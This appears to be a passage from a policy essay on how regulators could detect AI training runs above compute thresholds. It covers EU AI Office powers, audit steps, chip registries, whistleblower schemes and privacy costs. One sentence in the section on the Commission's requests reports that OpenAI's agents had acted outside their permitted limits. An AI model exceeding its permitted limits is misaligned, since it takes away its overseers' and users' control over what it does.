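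An auditor could then check the training transcript to see whether the model saw 35 trillion tokens or 44 trillion. This may still not settle the matter. If the auditor estimated 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, give or take 10 per cent, the true figure could be as low as 9.5 × 10^25. Further investigation might not be worth the effort, and the overseer could reasonably close the case if the developer agreed to carry out the duties anyway.

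A developer whose total is above the threshold owes certain duties, but exceeding the threshold isn't an offence in itself. A developer that made an honest mistake can correct its declaration and start meeting those duties. Proving that the developer lied requires further evidence about what its staff knew when they signed.

The order of the steps can vary. If an employee hands over an internal plan that lists five sites, for example, the overseer would be right to secure the records before questioning the developer.

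Suppose that questions clear four in five of the false alarms, that preserved records clear four in five of the rest, and that neither step clears a real run. The overseer would question 59 customers, request detailed records on 19 and audit 11, or about 1 per cent of the original thousand. These clearance rates are invented, and a skilled liar might get through the questions, but even with much worse rates, most customers' work would not be inspected.

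### What the European Commission can demand

In 2024, Heim and colleagues complained in *Governing Through the Cloud* that neither the AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 had produced practical ways to spot-check developers and gather evidence. The EU has since partly filled that gap. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers over their developers since 2 August 2026.

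The Commission can ask a developer for the documents the AI Act requires and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. That seems broad enough to cover invoices and cloud contracts. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says a developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

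But the article lets the Commission send these requests to the developer, not to a cloud company that merely rented out the chips. In the example, the Commission would have to ask the developer for the fifth provider's bill, which the developer has a reason to withhold.

If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect in August. They allow access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity.

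This access is of limited use for counting compute. The parameters reveal N, but not the number of training tokens, D, and the machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it. An evaluator would also need the training records, and the Commission would have to show that such access suited the purpose of the evaluation.

The safeguards in the regulation would suit a compute audit well:

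- The Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when.
- It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice.
- Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security.
- Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

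If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision, which gives the developer some certainty. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if it relied on incomplete or misleading information. A developer that got its case closed by leaving out a provider could therefore face reopened proceedings if that provider's bill surfaced later.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years. If a provider discarded its billing records after three years, the Commission could therefore still have time to impose a fine but lack the best evidence for it.

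In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if a first look at the evidence shows a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. A disputed compute total would rarely meet that test without some sign that the model itself was dangerous.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office stronger powers. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as an inspection requires. They can order a company to retain data and can appoint outside auditors. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

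These powers resemble the later steps of the procedure above, but they apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the company that developed the underlying model. The duty to count training compute applies to the model itself, so it is unclear whether the AI Office could inspect a chatbot company's offices to check a training total. The premises must also be in the EU and belong to the company under investigation, and a Texas cluster rented from an American cloud company meets neither condition.

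The Illinois audits due from 2028 won't reach undeclared runs either.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office. He writes that the office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the 10^25 threshold.

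Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By Mondaq's account, neither set was about verifying a compute total.

In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies, and receiving a request from it did not mean that a company had broken the law.

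A spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had acted outside their permitted limits. The Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments could test what a model can do, but checking a training transcript would also require hardware that could rerun parts of the training.

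### Finding runs that the records miss

In the population of 1,000 customers, one undeclared run was never flagged. A run on a developer's own chips may leave no rental record at all. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a harder version of this problem, in which a well-funded developer spreads its own hardware over many small sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and rates six countermeasures:

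| Countermeasure | Effect against non-state actors | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
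| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The ratings are Rahman's own judgements and aren't based on trials of the countermeasures. They also assume much stricter limits on training than any country has adopted. The reasons behind the ratings are still useful for deciding which measures would help with an ordinary split run.

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip, when it changes hands and when its owner scraps it. Location checks would confirm that a chip is at its registered location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Most chips now in use lack this feature, and manufacturers can add it later only to chips that already have suitable firmware. For rented chips, a registry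 would list the cloud company as the owner and would not identify the customer. It is therefore most useful at developers' own sites, where there are no bills to check.

Rahman favours whistleblower programmes because they work with existing hardware and a run spread over many sites needs many people to install and maintain it. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules, and Rahman wants a parallel scheme for unauthorised training. A developer that rents from five cloud companies needs far fewer of its own staff at the sites, so it may have fewer potential informants than Rahman's scenario suggests.

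The EU already has a way to receive such reports. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes separate, confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could lead the AI Office to open an inquiry.

The memory limit would change which clusters owners have to register. Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster by its speed, but its memory also affects how large a model it can train. Rahman would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 Nvidia H100s, even if it was slow. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and would remain exempt. He estimates the limit would raise the cost of an unregistered 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

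Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to a suspected site. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. One visit can produce evidence about the other sites in a run, but he advises inspectors to coordinate their visits, because a run can continue after losing a site. Investigators can also audit the finances of organisations that seem to have bought a lot of computing equipment without disclosing it.

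Rahman rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against non-state actors but rejects them because they would have to slow household connections far below today's speeds. He dismisses traffic monitoring because most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer could see only its volume and route. This is a good argument against watching the whole internet for training runs, but a weaker one against asking two cloud companies how much data passed between two named clusters, because the overseer already has reason to suspect those clusters and is checking one explanation.

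### Layers of checks or smaller clusters

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues and a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, both recommend whistleblower programmes to address undeclared training. The RAND paper focuses on how governments could verify many possible rules, while the treaty would set specific, very low limits.

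Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification. Their methods include sensors, security features in chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. If three independent checks would each miss a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The benefit shrinks if the checks share a weakness, for example if the sensors and the chip records both depend on a list of sites that the developer supplied.

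As Rahman describes it, the treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10^23, would fall in the monitored range. Each provider's share of the five-provider run would be about 21 times the ban's limit, so investigators could find a breach without adding the shares together.

The treaty would also require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips, about 1/6,300 of the speed threshold in Executive Order 14110. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. A single contributor to Covenant-72B, with eight of the newer B200 chips, would apparently have had to register.

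Registration at that level would give an overseer a far more complete record of where training could happen. Several clusters below the limit could still work together, a gap that Rahman's memory limit is meant to narrow. For thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26, though, registration seems out of proportion. It would cover many universities and small firms whose clusters could never matter to the total, and an overseer can already rule most of them out from a provider's bill. The layered approach fits existing laws better because an overseer can limit additional checks to customers whose totals remain in doubt.

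### Privacy, competition and cost

Heim and colleagues favour monitoring by compute providers but raise several objections to it, most obviously privacy. Customers rent machines on the understanding that the provider won't study their work, and companies with offices and data centres in several countries face conflicting rules about who may see what. Heim and colleagues reply that the records providers already hold are mostly enough, without access to code or data.

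That works well for the early steps of an investigation, but it doesn't cover an audit, where somebody has to see confidential material. Audit rules have to protect that material by limiting who sees it and what they may report, and by setting how strong the grounds must be before the audit starts.

A related objection is that private companies shouldn't police their customers. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already give such tasks to other businesses. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some people, banks look for illicit money, and some countries make telecoms companies keep records of what their customers do. The telecoms example may not reassure anyone who objects to monitoring, since such laws can cover every subscriber, but a compute scheme that starts with the largest bills affects far fewer people.

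The competition objection arises because a few companies rent out most large-scale computing, and several of them also develop AI or have close ties to a developer. US and UK competition authorities were already examining these relationships in 2024. New duties might strengthen the large providers further, and a provider could learn from an investigation that the regulator had concerns about a rival's model. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their measures would apply only to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

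Split runs weaken that reply, because finding them requires low reporting floors that could cover customers spending as little as $350,000. Heim and colleagues had much larger businesses in mind. But reporting a bill takes little work, and the overseer can reserve questions and audits for customers whose combined total could reach the threshold. It can also send a preservation order to a provider's legal staff and forbid them to share it with colleagues who build competing models.

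American cloud companies could also lose business abroad because of monitoring, particularly from foreign governments that don't want US officials to learn about their computing. Heim and colleagues suggest that common privacy standards and adoption by several countries would help, but they admit nobody has worked out how to win broad international support.

Under the July amendments, the AI Office can recover its full supervision and enforcement costs from a company that doesn't comply. A similar rule for compute would make a developer that hid a provider pay for the audit that found it. The 50 or so customers flagged by mistake would still bear the cost of answering questions, which is another reason to keep those questions short.
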